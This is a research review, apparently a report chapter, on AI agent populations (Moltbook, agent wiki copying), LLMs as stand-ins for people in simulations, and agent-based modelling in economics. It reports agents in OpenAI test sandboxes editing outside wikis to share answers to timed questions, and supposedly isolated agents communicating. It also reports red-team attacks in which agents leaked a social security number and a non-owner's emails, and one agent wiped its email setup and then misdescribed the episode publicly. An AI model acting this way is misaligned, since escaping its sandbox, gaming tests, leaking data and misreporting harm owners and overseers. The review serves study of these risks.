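For *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) collected 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from Moltbook's first eight months. About 185,000 agents wrote them, far fewer than the 1.5 million that Moltbook had registered. The security firm Wiz found that roughly 17,000 people controlled those 1.5 million accounts, an average of 88 each. Activity peaked at about 124,000 agents a week during the launch and later fell by more than 90%. The researchers excluded the 0.8% of posts that spam bots had flooded, which had about half of the stored comments.

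What remained looked a lot like human social media. A few posts attracted huge discussions while most got little attention, and a ten-hour-old post received new comments at roughly a tenth the rate of a one-hour-old post. The clearest difference was in voting. On Reddit, a discussion with ten times as many comments gets about ten times as many upvotes, but on Moltbook it gets only about six times as many. De Marzo and colleagues ruled out several explanations, such as hidden downvotes, but don't know the cause.

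### Whether agents influence one another

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested for influence in two ways. They first checked whether an agent's next ten posts moved towards the subjects of its best-rated recent posts and away from those of its worst-rated ones. The posts moved no more with the real ratings than with randomly shuffled ones. They then compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on someone else's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. The later posts were no closer in meaning to the post it had commented on. The researchers call this "interaction without influence".

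These tests would not detect quick reactions. *MoltGraph* (2026), a dataset of who interacted with whom over time, includes many comments that set off rapid activity by other agents. Both findings can be right, since an agent may answer a comment immediately and then return to its usual subject.

A population can also change through which agents join and stay, even if individual agents don't change. In *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) followed 42 Moltbook forums over 100 days. Posts became significantly more alike in 12 forums and less alike in eight, and most pairs of forums developed more distinct vocabularies. But long-standing agents did not converge in their language. Newcomers tended to sound like their forum from the start, and those that fitted in stayed active longer. A reckless assistant could take over a market through the same kind of selection.

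Individual agents seem to become more repetitive. In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) measured how much an agent's posts and comments differed from one another in meaning, on a scale where two unrelated Reddit posts score about 0.89. In a typical week, one agent's output scored 0.49, compared with 0.79 for one Reddit user's. The agents' score fell by about 0.013 a week over their first four weeks, and the agents also became slightly more similar to one another.

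Owners may cause some of these changes. Of 53 owners who answered a survey by Lai and colleagues, 94% had changed their agent's setup, and about two-thirds did so at least weekly. The survey went only to owners of agents that stood out from their peers, and only 19% of those contacted gave usable answers, so other owners may be less involved. But when two agents start to sound alike, one may have read the other's output, or their owners may have given them similar instructions.

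In a different setting, agents clearly did copy one another. In May and June 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing discovered that they could edit some small German wikis from inside their sandboxes. They used the wikis to share answers to timed questions. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) analysed 5,929 edits under 1,201 usernames. Newcomers had about a one-in-five chance of choosing a page that accounted for a fifth of the last 100 edits. When the usual wording on the page they chose differed from the wording in recent edits, they followed the page 72% of the time.

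The researchers reproduced the overall pattern by simulating newcomers with very simple behaviour. Each newcomer either started a page or picked one of the last 100 edits at random and wrote on that page. In the simulation, 2.8% of pages attracted at least 20 usernames, compared with 3.1% on the real wiki. The uneven attention on Moltbook may also result from little more than a feed that prioritises recent activity, so it isn't strong evidence that agents form a society.

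The wiki agents lasted about an hour, remembered nothing from earlier runs and needed what others had written. Moltbook agents have standing instructions and little reason to change their subject, which could explain why they seem harder to influence. If so, short-lived agents doing tasks may be easier to manipulate. Anyone who wrote on the wiki first could set a convention for later agents without access to the models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated, so population effects can appear by accident.

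### Who is really posting

A person can write a post and publish it through an agent's account, tell an agent to post something now, or give it standing instructions and leave it alone. Readers see the same thing in each case. An early security flaw in Moltbook made the first option easy by letting people post as any agent. *When Agents Talk* (2026) also describes people who bypassed the site's checks and posted large amounts of spam.

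Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate people from agents by the timing of their posts. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at regular intervals, while a person intervenes at irregular times. Li therefore calculated each account's coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. Suppose two accounts each post every four hours on average. Gaps of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours give the first a coefficient of about 0.2. The second posts in a burst and then stops for most of a day, and its gaps of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 19.5 hours give a coefficient of about 2. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

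By this measure, 15.3% of accounts were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest were unclear. These figures cover only the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts in the first two weeks. The other 82% had posted too little to classify.

Li then traced six themes that had made headlines to the first account that posted about each:

| Theme | Timing of the first account | Fall in the theme's share of posts after a shutdown |
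|---|---|---|
| AI consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| "Crustafarianism", a lobster-themed religion | Irregular | 2.9-fold |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Manifestos against humanity | Unclear | 7.2-fold |
| Agents' talk of "my human" | Not classifiable | 3.9-fold |
| Secret languages | Not classifiable | 1.6-fold |

Li concludes that people were behind the first four themes, and that "my human" came from Moltbook's own suggestions to agents. No theme began with a clearly autonomous account, but only four of the accounts that started themes could be classified, and only 15.3% of classifiable accounts counted as autonomous. A random sample of four would have a 51% chance (0.847⁴) of including no autonomous accounts. The declines after the shutdown are also ambiguous, because "my human" fell more than consciousness or Crustafarianism did, even though Li does not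 attribute it to human prompting.

The timing measure has a more basic problem, because agents decide at each heartbeat whether to post. If an agent posts with probability p each time it wakes, independently of what it did before, its coefficient of variation is √(1 − p). An agent that posts at one heartbeat in four would score 0.87 with no human involvement. To score below 0.5, it would have to post at more than three-quarters of its heartbeats. A regular schedule doesn't prove autonomy either, since a person can run a script on a timer. The accounts that Li classed as autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day, or about every two hours, although Moltbook instructed agents to wait at least four hours between visits.

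Li checked the method mainly against a shutdown. A security breach took Moltbook offline for about two days, and owners had to reconnect their agents afterwards. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this as confirmation that irregular accounts depended on people. But an owner who reconnects an agent quickly may still let it write its own posts. Li also reports that the share of autonomous accounts jumped to 47.9% in the days after the restart and attributes this to autonomous agents coming back before people did, which contradicts the first explanation.

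The bot farm that Li found is much more convincing. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in the early data, nearly all on one day, and often commented on the same post within seconds of one another. Someone who only counted comments could have mistaken this for a burst of social activity.

In *Behind the Prompt*, Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) argue that while owners' instructions are private, no method can determine whether an individual post originated with the agent or its owner. For any post an agent might write by itself, an owner could have written an instruction that produces the same text at the same time. They allow a few exceptions. A reply that appears seconds after an unexpected event is probably automatic, because nobody had time to write an instruction. Researchers can also compare large groups of accounts or ask for the instructions.

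The group evidence suggests a mixture of automation and human involvement. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) found that half of posts received their first comment within about 34 seconds, which suggests automation. It also cites an earlier study in which activity peaked during American and European business hours, a sign of human involvement. Both patterns would occur if owners often prompted the posts and agents commented on them automatically.

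All this weakens the earlier claims to different degrees. The headline stories are no longer good evidence that AI agents spontaneously develop religions or hostility, even though Li has not shown that people wrote the posts behind them. The statistics on attention still describe Moltbook, but Moltbook is a mixture of people, scripts and agents. De Marzo and colleagues fairly reply that there is too much activity for people to control each interaction, but owners can steer agents through standing instructions without doing that. The finding of "interaction without influence" is weakened more, because Li, Li and Zhou assumed that no humans were in the loop. If owners fix their agents' subjects in advance, the agents' failure to change is weak evidence of what less constrained agents would do. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), a study of how Moltbook accounts talk about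 identity, more cautiously limits its conclusions to text that looks as if an agent wrote it.

Moltbook is relevant to multipolar risk even though humans are involved, since agents that work for companies and consumers will have owners too. But the remedy for hostile posts depends on their cause. Developers need to change the models if the models turn hostile when they talk to one another, while the platform needs rules for owners if owners ask for hostile posts to attract attention.

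### Live agents with known owners

A compromise between laboratory and field studies is to put a few agents in a realistic setting and record everything. In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues did this in *Agents of Chaos* with six OpenClaw agents, four running on the open model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, long-term memory, a shared chat service and control of their own virtual computers. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers used them normally or tried to make them fail.

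Many of the attempts worked. One agent, Jarvis, refused to reveal a social security number from its owner's email but disclosed the number when a stranger asked for the whole message. Another, Ash, gave a list of 124 emails to a researcher who was not its owner after the researcher claimed to be in a hurry.

The logs also helped establish who had caused what. A researcher asked Ash to keep a made-up password secret and then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it offered to reset its whole email setup, and did so once the researcher agreed. This locked Ash out of its account but left the message on the provider's server. The next day, Ash's owner asked it to post about what had happened. Its post on Moltbook presented the episode as proof that it could refuse harmful requests, and another agent then listed Ash as a credential thief. The logs show that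 people had requested both the deletion and the post, though to a reader of Moltbook this would look like a spontaneous dispute between two agents.

Even the people running the study misread events at first. Two agents once seemed stuck in an endless conversation, and their owner panicked and shut one down. In fact, a user had been prompting them every few messages. When the researchers told two agents to keep replying to each other, the agents ended the exchange themselves after about an hour.

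Shapira and colleagues found that their agents rarely acted without a human request, even when told to be autonomous. This may not hold for later models or other tasks, since the agents on the German wikis cooperated a few months later without anyone asking them to. The case studies also don't show how often failures happen, because the researchers were looking for weaknesses and let strangers talk to the agents directly, against OpenClaw's security advice. Six agents are also too few to produce most population-level outcomes.

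### Records that would make these cases usable

Much of the uncertainty about Moltbook comes from missing records that a platform or agent provider could keep:

| Record | What it would help to establish | Problem without it |
|---|---|---|
| A permanent identifier for each agent, with its model and version | Whether agents behave alike because they share a model | On the wikis, one agent could use several usernames |
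| An anonymous code for each owner | How many people are behind the agents | In *MoltGraph*, no X account except that of Moltbook's creator has more than four agents, while Wiz's figures imply an average of 88 per person |
| Dated copies of each agent's instructions | Whether the agent changed or its owner changed it | Moltbook owners' instructions are private |
| The trigger for each action: a schedule, another agent or a person | Whether the agent acted without a prompt | Li had to guess from timing |
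| What the agent read before it acted | Whether one agent could have influenced another | The wiki logs show what was visible, but not what agents read |

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR also wants investigations of serious incidents to establish which safeguards were active and how the agents' reasoning developed.

Somebody also has to preserve the records. The wikis' moderator deleted almost everything the agents had written, and the full history is public only because four researchers and the wiki operator recovered it. But publishing everything would be risky, since Brach and colleagues found passwords and access keys in Moltbook posts. A platform could instead give approved researchers access to complete logs under privacy rules. Meta would probably make that decision for Moltbook, since it bought the site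 in March 2026, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026).

Even complete logs would not fully separate influence from similarity, because agents with similar instructions may choose to read the same posts. A platform could address this by randomly varying what agents see. For example, it could hide vote counts from some agents and check whether their later posts differ from the other agents' posts. It should assign all of an owner's agents to the same condition, since an owner who notices one agent doing well may copy its instructions to the others.

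## Whether language models can stand in for people in simulations

Structural risks depend on how people react to AI. If machines take over most paid work, the outcome depends heavily on whether workers strike, voters demand new rules and officials follow orders they dislike. Nobody can run that experiment on a real society, so some researchers simulate the people too. They use language models as stand-ins for human participants in a survey, experiment or simulation, which is useful only if the models react as people would.

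### How researchers build a stand-in

The simplest way to have a language model stand in for a person is to describe the person in a prompt ("You are a 40-year old Hispanic man"), add the question or message that the person would see, and record the model's answer. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) recommends richer material, such as the transcript of a long interview, because a demographic label alone encourages stereotyped answers. It also suggests asking the model to predict, as an outside expert, how people would respond, instead of playing one of them.

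A simulation that runs over time needs more parts. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74 recent studies in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* and described the usual ones. A persona describes the agent, and a memory store records what has happened to it. The model summarises those memories in a reflection step and chooses the agent's next action in a planning step. Each step is typically another prompt. Suppose a simulated office worker hears that her employer is replacing her team. The program looks up related memories, such as a neighbour's dismissal, adds them to her persona, and prompts the model for her response. Her colleagues then remember that response, which affects what they do.

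A simulation that uses language models in place of people could be accurate in three senses. Each model might answer like the particular person it represents. An intervention, such as a promise of retraining, might change the models' average answer as much as it would change people's. Or the models might interact as people do and produce the same group outcome, such as a strike that spreads or dies out. Studying structural risks mostly requires accurate group outcomes, but researchers have tested individual answers and average effects far more.

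### Matching individuals

A digital twin is a stand-in for one real person, built from data about that person. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built each twin by prompting a language model with all of one person's answers to more than 500 questions on personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other subjects. They then gave 1,784 people and their twins the same new questions in 19 studies. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a certain article or apply for a certain job.

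Accuracy here is one minus the average gap between a person's answer and their twin's, with the gap expressed as a fraction of the scale's length. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. The second measure, correlation across people, shows whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that also gave higher answers than other twins.

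| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full digital twin | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Random answers score well because a guess on a short scale is rarely very far off. If people's answers were spread evenly over a scale, someone who always chose the midpoint would score 0.75, about the same as the twins. Correlation is more informative here. The twins' correlation of 0.197 means they account for about 4% of the variation between people (0.197²). The hundreds of extra answers raised the correlation somewhat but did not significantly improve accuracy over demographic facts alone.

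An earlier study had much more encouraging results. It built stand-ins from long interviews with 1,052 people, and these predicted survey answers 85% as well as the people's own answers from two weeks before. Peng and colleagues point out that this study calculated correlation across questions for each person. A model can do well on that measure by knowing which opinions are popular, without knowing anything about the individual. It is also unclear how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions. Still, interviews may reveal more about a person than questionnaires do, and the two studies don't show whether that is the case.

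Errors about individuals would matter less if they cancelled out, since an election forecast doesn't need to get each voter right. In the twin study they cancelled only partly. The twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues equate to the error from surveying roughly ten people. A pollster can reduce that error by surveying more people, but adding more twins would not help if they are all biased in the same direction.

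### Matching the effect of an intervention

The best evidence that language models can stand in for people comes from using them to predict the results of experiments. Steve Bickley, of Queensland University of Technology, describes a *Nature* study led by the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar, which covered 70 American survey experiments with almost 120,000 participants. Her team gave GPT-4 descriptions of hypothetical respondents and the messages the real participants had read. GPT-4 ranked the messages well by effectiveness but overestimated their effects by about a factor of two. Averaging its forecasts with human ones predicted the results better than either alone.

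According to Anthis and colleagues, early results from the same project gave GPT-4 a score of 91% on a measure of correlation that adjusts for sampling error, and laypeople a score of 84%. So most of these results were fairly easy to guess. Anthis and colleagues note that nobody reported how GPT-4 did on the results people found hard to guess, where a simulation would be most useful.

*The AI interviewer*, a paper on interviews conducted by language models, cites a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. Many structural risks involve such interactions, for example when job losses have a different effect in a country whose government no longer relies on income tax.

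For most policies there is no experiment to check a simulation against, so researchers check whether the simulated answers resemble real survey answers. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether a simulation that passes this check can also estimate effects accurately. They simulated 59,508 people from 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment on 11 ways to change climate attitudes and behaviour. Three small, older models predicted individual answers about as well as standard regressions fitted to human data, but their estimates of the effects were off by roughly 9 percentage points, compared with roughly 4 for the regressions.

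A language model can predict people's answers poorly and still predict the effect of an argument well, or the reverse, because the effect is the difference between two answers. Suppose 60% of people support a tax on AI companies, and an argument for it raises support to 65%. A model that predicts 50% before the argument and 55% after is ten points too low both times but gets the effect exactly right. A model that predicts 62% both times is at most three points off but predicts no effect.

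Li and Ji also found that simulations that closely matched people's answers did not reliably predict the effects of interventions. Across countries, the correlation between errors in answers and errors in effects was only 0.10. When they chose the prompt that best reproduced the answers of people who had seen no intervention, errors in predicted effects increased in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. In the worst case, the error rose from 8 to 44 points, which a researcher could not have detected without experimental data.

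The models were worst at predicting what people do. Among the human participants, belief in climate change had a correlation of 0.11 with taking environmental action. Among GPT-4o-mini's simulated participants, the correlation was between 0.39 and 0.75, depending on the prompt. The model seems to greatly exaggerate how much people act on their opinions. A simulation with this flaw could show citizens resisting a change that real citizens would complain about and then accept.

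Even a close match between a model's prediction and a real effect may mean little. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) re-examined GPT-4's predictions for 156 comparisons from the *Nature* study's archive. It counted a prediction as a match if the whole 90% confidence interval for its error lay within 0.20 standard deviations of zero. Many real effects are so small that a prediction of no effect would pass this test. For example, if an experiment finds an effect of 0.05 standard deviations with a standard error of 0.05, the interval for a prediction of no effect runs from about −0.03 to 0.13, which counts as a match.

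GPT-4 matched 58 of the 156 comparisons. Always predicting zero would have matched 72, including 42 of GPT-4's 58. The other 16 show that GPT-4 could partly predict which messages work, since a model whose predictions were pure noise would be expected to match fewer than two of them. But many of GPT-4's predictions failed to match because they were exaggerated. When Shao and colleagues scaled them using the results of the other experiments, the number of matches rose to 76.

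That correction may not carry over to other models. Shao and colleagues also tested the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on two experiments that told people how many of their compatriots cared about climate change. The human participants changed their beliefs about social norms by 0.351 standard deviations, while the participants simulated by Sonnet changed theirs by only 0.065. Shao and colleagues singled out this result after seeing the data, so it needs to be replicated. If it holds, simulated participants overreact to information with some models and underreact with others, so no single correction will work for every model.

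### Why variety matters

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described a model in which a group can behave very differently from its average member. Each of 100 people has a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins. Suppose the thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Now two people are rioting, so the person with threshold 2 joins, and this continues until all 100 are rioting.

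If one person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first person still starts, but nobody is willing to be second, and the riot ends with one rioter. The average threshold rises from 49.5 to 49.51, a change no survey would detect.

Reducing the variety in thresholds has an equally large effect. Suppose a simulation gets the average right but moves everyone's threshold halfway towards it. The thresholds then run from about 25 to 74, so nobody starts, and the simulation predicts calm where the real crowd would riot. The same applies to a strike or a bank run, where the outcome can depend on a few unusual people.

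Language models tend to reduce variety among simulated people. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, say that models act as an "average persona". They reviewed 21 simulation studies and found that fewer than half had checked how much the simulated people varied. Most of the studies that checked reported less variety than among real people. Some group outcomes can occur without much variety. In Thomas Schelling's model of housing, neighbourhoods become segregated even if everyone has the same mild preference for similar neighbours. But a researcher has to know whether the outcome being studied depends on variety before relying on a uniform population.

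Language models may be particularly bad at standing in for people who resist. Anthis and colleagues warn that companies train models to be helpful and agreeable, which can make simulated people unrealistically cooperative. If so, simulations would lack stubborn and angry people, who are often the first to strike or refuse an order.

### Matching collective behaviour

The most direct test is to put language models into a group experiment that people have already done. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, did this with a game played by several hundred people on a network. Each round, every player chose to cooperate or defect, and the choice applied to all of that player's neighbours. If two neighbours both cooperated, each earned 7 points from the other. If only one cooperated, the defector earned 10 and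 the cooperator got nothing. If both defected, neither got anything.

The researchers tried nine models and continued with Llama 4, which came closest to the human results. Groups of Llama 4 agents reproduced the overall pattern, in which cooperation falls early and then settles. But on a grid where everyone had four neighbours, individual cooperation rates varied less among the agents than among people, with a standard deviation of 0.069 compared with 0.170. On a less regular network the difference was small, with 0.148 for the agents and 0.158 for people. The agents also responded differently from people to what their neighbours had just done. The match with the overall curve is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers picked the model for matching that curve.

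A simulation can get the effect of a policy backwards if models respond to each other differently than people do, even when each model's choices match a person's. *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proves this with two players who each choose 0 or 1 at random and then choose again, hoping to match. Normally both repeat their first choice, so they match half the time. If the second player sees the first player's choice, two people would always match if the second copied it, while two models would never match if the second chose the opposite. Each player still chooses 1 exactly half the time in every case, so a check on individual choices would find no difference between people and models, even though sharing information helps the people and harms the models.

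The same researchers built a benchmark from 30 classic social experiments. The best model scored 0.847 at predicting the direction of each effect. When agents running on a model had to produce the effect by interacting, the best score was 0.453 on the same scale. A model can therefore predict how people behave without reproducing that behavior in a simulation. This gives researchers a reason to ask for a forecast before they build an elaborate simulation.

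*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) found that groups of language models standing in for people often start out behaving like people and then diverge. In one test, four players each receive 20 points per round and decide how many to put into a common pool. Every point in the pool pays 0.4 points to each player, so the group gains from each point contributed but the contributor loses 0.6. People start by giving about half their points and give less over time. Eight of eleven models were close to the human level in the first round, but none was in the tenth, and seven gave more by the end. Contributions from a simple rule-based player that cooperates when others do fell from 48% to 7%, much as people's do.

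Bin Tareaf's result on punishment is the most worrying one for anyone who wants to test institutions with language models. When people can pay to fine those who contribute too little, contributions usually rise. But contributions fell when fines were allowed in four of the nine models where Bin Tareaf could make the comparison. A policymaker who relied on those four models would have rejected a rule that usually works with people.

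Irrelevant details could matter as much as the rules. In a different game, listing the two actions in the opposite order cut one model's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points. Most such changes in presentation made no significant difference, but a researcher can't tell in advance which ones will. Bin Tareaf used open models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so his figures don't show how the best current models would do.

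### Emergence or memory

A simulation can also give the right answer because the model has read about the original experiment. Researchers have argued about this problem, called data leakage, most over a "naming game". Two agents each choose a name from a list and earn points if the names match. They then switch partners, and no agent sees the whole group. Groups of language models usually settle on one name, as groups of people do. Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli reported this in 2025 as a social convention that emerged without central control.

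Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models may just be reproducing what their training data contains about such games. They gave the instructions to 14 models and asked what the setup resembled. Most identified a coordination game, answered that players should repeat a successful choice, and often predicted that everyone would converge. If the models were drawing on their training data in this way, the experiment can't show whether they formed a new convention or reproduced a known result.

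In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) argued that the advice the models gave would not produce agreement across a group. If every pair kept its first successful name, different pairs would settle on different names. The models also treated the game as being against one opponent, not a population. And a small group of agents that always used another name could overturn an established convention, which should not happen if the models were following a memorized script.

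Bin Tareaf later ran a test that partly supports both sides. In his version of the game, several models agreed from the first interaction, always on the first name in the list. When he gave each agent the list in a different order, seven of eight models still reached agreement in every run, but took roughly 1.5 to 2.5 times as long. The models that had agreed at once still settled on the same name as before. So the agents do negotiate to some extent, but they also share a preference for certain names, which helps them agree sooner.

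Conventions change differently in groups of language models than in groups of people. In experiments with people, a determined minority needs to make up 21% to 25% of the group to overturn a convention. Bin Tareaf could estimate this figure for seven models. None fell in that range, and five needed 30% or more.

The dispute matters less if the simulated agents represent AI agents. Shared preferences and memories from training are a problem when simulating people, but real AI agents have them too, so they are part of what researchers want to study.

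### Whether better methods and larger models will help

Anthis and colleagues accept many of these criticisms but think the problems can be solved. The five they list are too little diversity, bias about particular groups, excessive agreeableness, human-looking answers produced by non-human processes, and poor performance in new situations. Their remedies include using richer personal data, training on the results of human experiments, and publishing predictions before the human data exist. For now, they recommend using models in place of people mainly for pilot studies and for exploring ideas, where a false lead does little harm.

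Some evidence supports this optimism. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on individual responses from 210 past experiments, which improved the models' predictions for unseen studies. The evidence for using richer personal data is more mixed, since the 500 answers in the digital-twin study added little beyond basic demographics.

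Larger models should help with some tasks. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) tested 85 models that differed only in size and amount of training, plus 35 larger ones. Most predictions of opinions and behaviour improved steadily with scale. Improvement was slower for groups who write little of the English-language web, and for predictions of how a person's life would change over the years. Scale did not help models reproduce certain human biases, such as the tendency to avoid risks.

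Ziems and colleagues studied only single agents that answered multiple-choice questions. The evidence on groups is thinner and less consistent. Of the four models from one family that Bin Tareaf tested, the largest played most like people in a game where players try to guess slightly below each other's number. But in the first round of the common-pool game, it gave only 15% of its points, while people give about half and the next-largest model gave exactly half.

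Anthis and colleagues hope that stand-ins will eventually simulate things that no experiment with people could cover, such as a large change in government policy. They suggest checking such a simulation by testing its components on real people. That would catch many errors, but the riot and the matching game both show that a simulation of a group can be wrong even when every component looks nearly right. Researchers would also need to test how people respond to one another, preferably in groups large enough for unusual members to affect the outcome.

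Taillandier and colleagues are more cautious. They consider exploratory use defensible under certain conditions, but say current methods can't support precise forecasts of elections or policy effects. To explain causes, they would put language models inside conventional simulations with explicit rules, although those simulations have calibration problems too. They also warn of "physics washing", where a rigorous simulated environment makes untested simulated people look more credible than they are.

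### Reactions to a world nobody has seen

Gradual disempowerment is probably the hardest case for using language models in place of people. Researchers want to know how people would behave once companies no longer need their labour and governments no longer need their taxes. No survey or experiment describes that world, so a model has to extrapolate from people who live in a very different one. In *Snake Oil or Panacea?*, Schlegelmilch and Dome (2026) found that methods which predict behaviour from written descriptions of a task can fail badly under new conditions, sometimes reversing a true relationship, and that standard checks did not reveal the problem.

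Bin Tareaf tested twelve language models on a modified ultimatum game. In the usual game, one player offers the other a share of 100 points, and if the other rejects it, both get nothing. People often reject offers below about a third because they seem unfair. In the modified game, anyone who rejected an offer received 40 points, so rejecting anything lower earned more than accepting it. Only one model set its limit at 40. Another rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which suggests that it had memorized the usual human limit instead of working out what the new rules implied. A third model accepted every offer, including offers of 10.

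Researchers could run a larger version of this test on a real break in history by asking a model trained only on text from before 2020 to simulate how households and governments would react to a pandemic, then comparing the results with what happened. A model trained on later text would be unsuitable because its training data would include the outcome, and Wu and colleagues warn that models may recognise past events even when researchers remove the names. Success would be encouraging, but it would be limited evidence that models can simulate how people would react to an economy that doesn't need workers, because people had lived through epidemics before 2020 and nobody has lived in such an economy.

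Asking real people how they would react only partly solves the problem, because they would also be guessing. The correlation of 0.11 between climate beliefs and action suggests that their answers would be a poor guide to what they would do. Researchers can instead run the same scenario many times with different assumptions about the stand-ins, such as how many of them are willing to act first. If the outcome hardly changes, the stand-ins don't have to match real people exactly. If it swings from calm to revolt, as in Granovetter's crowd, researchers at least learn what they need to measure in real people.

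## Lessons from agent-based modelling in economics

Economists have argued for about thirty years over whether a simulated society counts as evidence about a real one. The simulations are agent-based models (ABMs), computer models in which many individuals follow behavioural rules and their interactions produce the aggregate outcome. Programmers traditionally write those rules by hand, but most of the debate also applies to simulated towns and markets of AI agents.

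### How an agent-based model runs

A market with four buyers and four sellers is enough to show the steps:

1. The modeller gives each agent some private information. Here the buyers value an item at $10, $8, $6 and $4, and the sellers' costs are $3, $5, $7 and $9.
2. The modeller writes a rule for each type of agent. No buyer pays more than the item is worth to them, and no seller accepts less than cost. Economists call such agents "zero-intelligence" traders, because they otherwise act at random.
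3. The program picks a buyer and a seller at random. If the buyer's value is above the seller's cost, they trade at a random price in between and leave the market.
4. The program repeats this until no remaining pair can trade. It then adds up the gains, meaning each buyer's value minus the seller's cost.
5. The modeller runs the program many times with different random numbers.

Textbook supply and demand predicts two trades, at a price between $6 and $7, with a total gain of (10 − 3) + (8 − 5) = $10. In the simulation, each buyer might meet the seller whose cost is $1 below what that buyer will pay. All four pairs then trade, but the total gain is only $4. The average over many runs is about $7.34. If the program instead always matched the buyer willing to pay the most with the seller whose cost is lowest, every run would reach $10, even though the traders and their rules are the same.

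*Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance* (Axtell and Farmer, 2025), the main recent review of the field, describes each run of a model as a proof that certain starting conditions and rules are *sufficient* for a result. A run can't show that they are necessary, since other rules might produce the same result.

### Why its advocates wanted it

The standard models of whole economies, DSGE (dynamic stochastic general equilibrium) models, typically replace millions of households with one representative household that plans optimally. They also assume an equilibrium, in which everyone's plans fit together. These assumptions keep the mathematics manageable but make panics hard to represent. *On parameter identifiability problem in Agent Based economical models* (Di Molfetta, 2016) quotes a 2010 speech by Jean-Claude Trichet, then president of the European Central Bank, who said that policymakers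 in the financial crisis "felt abandoned by conventional tools". Trichet recommended agent-based modelling as one alternative.

The agents in an ABM can differ. In W. Brian Arthur's bar problem, people enjoy a bar only if the right number of others go. If everyone makes the same forecast, they all go or all stay at home, much as the identical AI agents in the traffic experiment jammed one road. Arthur found that if people use sufficiently varied forecasting methods, attendance settles close to the right number without anyone working out that number. ABMs can also include networks. If people hear about jobs from friends, a group that starts with better jobs may keep its advantage. A model where everyone sees the same vacancies would miss this effect.

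The third attraction of ABMs is that they can show how crises arise within a market. Axtell and Farmer cite a study of the 100 largest daily moves in American share prices between 1946 and 1987, which could link only about a third of them to outside news. In an early ABM, the Santa Fe stock market, traders learned from experience whether to follow price trends or judge a share by its dividends. Calm and turbulent periods alternated, as they do in real markets. When the modellers gave the traders a perfect understanding of dividends, the price stayed close to its correct value. In a later model, a bank borrows more whenever markets are calm, which pushes prices up until a small fall forces it to sell. This produces a crash roughly every ten years without any outside shock.

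Despite these attractions, most economists never adopted agent-based modelling. In *Why Agent-Based Modeling Never Happened in Economics* (Economist Writing Every Day), an economist who has built such models blames partly the method's promoters and partly a change in the profession. After an influential 1996 book on artificial societies, enthusiasts did more to promote the method than to build useful models with it. Meanwhile, data became easier to get, and economists turned to measuring the effects of real events directly. There were also serious objections to the method itself.

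### Too many possible rules

In 1999, the economist Thomas Sargent warned that modellers who give up perfect rationality could get lost in a "wilderness of bounded rationality", because there is usually one best way to pursue a goal but countless ways to fall short of it. Modellers who can choose any rule for how agents behave can produce almost any result.

Even a modelling choice that looks technical can decide the outcome. In 1992, Martin Nowak and Robert May placed simple agents on a grid, where each played a game with its neighbours and could cooperate or cheat. Cooperation survived, but all the agents updated their choices at the same time. A year later, Bernardo Huberman and Natalie Glance let the agents update at different times, and cooperation collapsed. Multi-agent AI experiments have similar timing problems. The booking agents, for example, failed partly because messages reached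 them too late.

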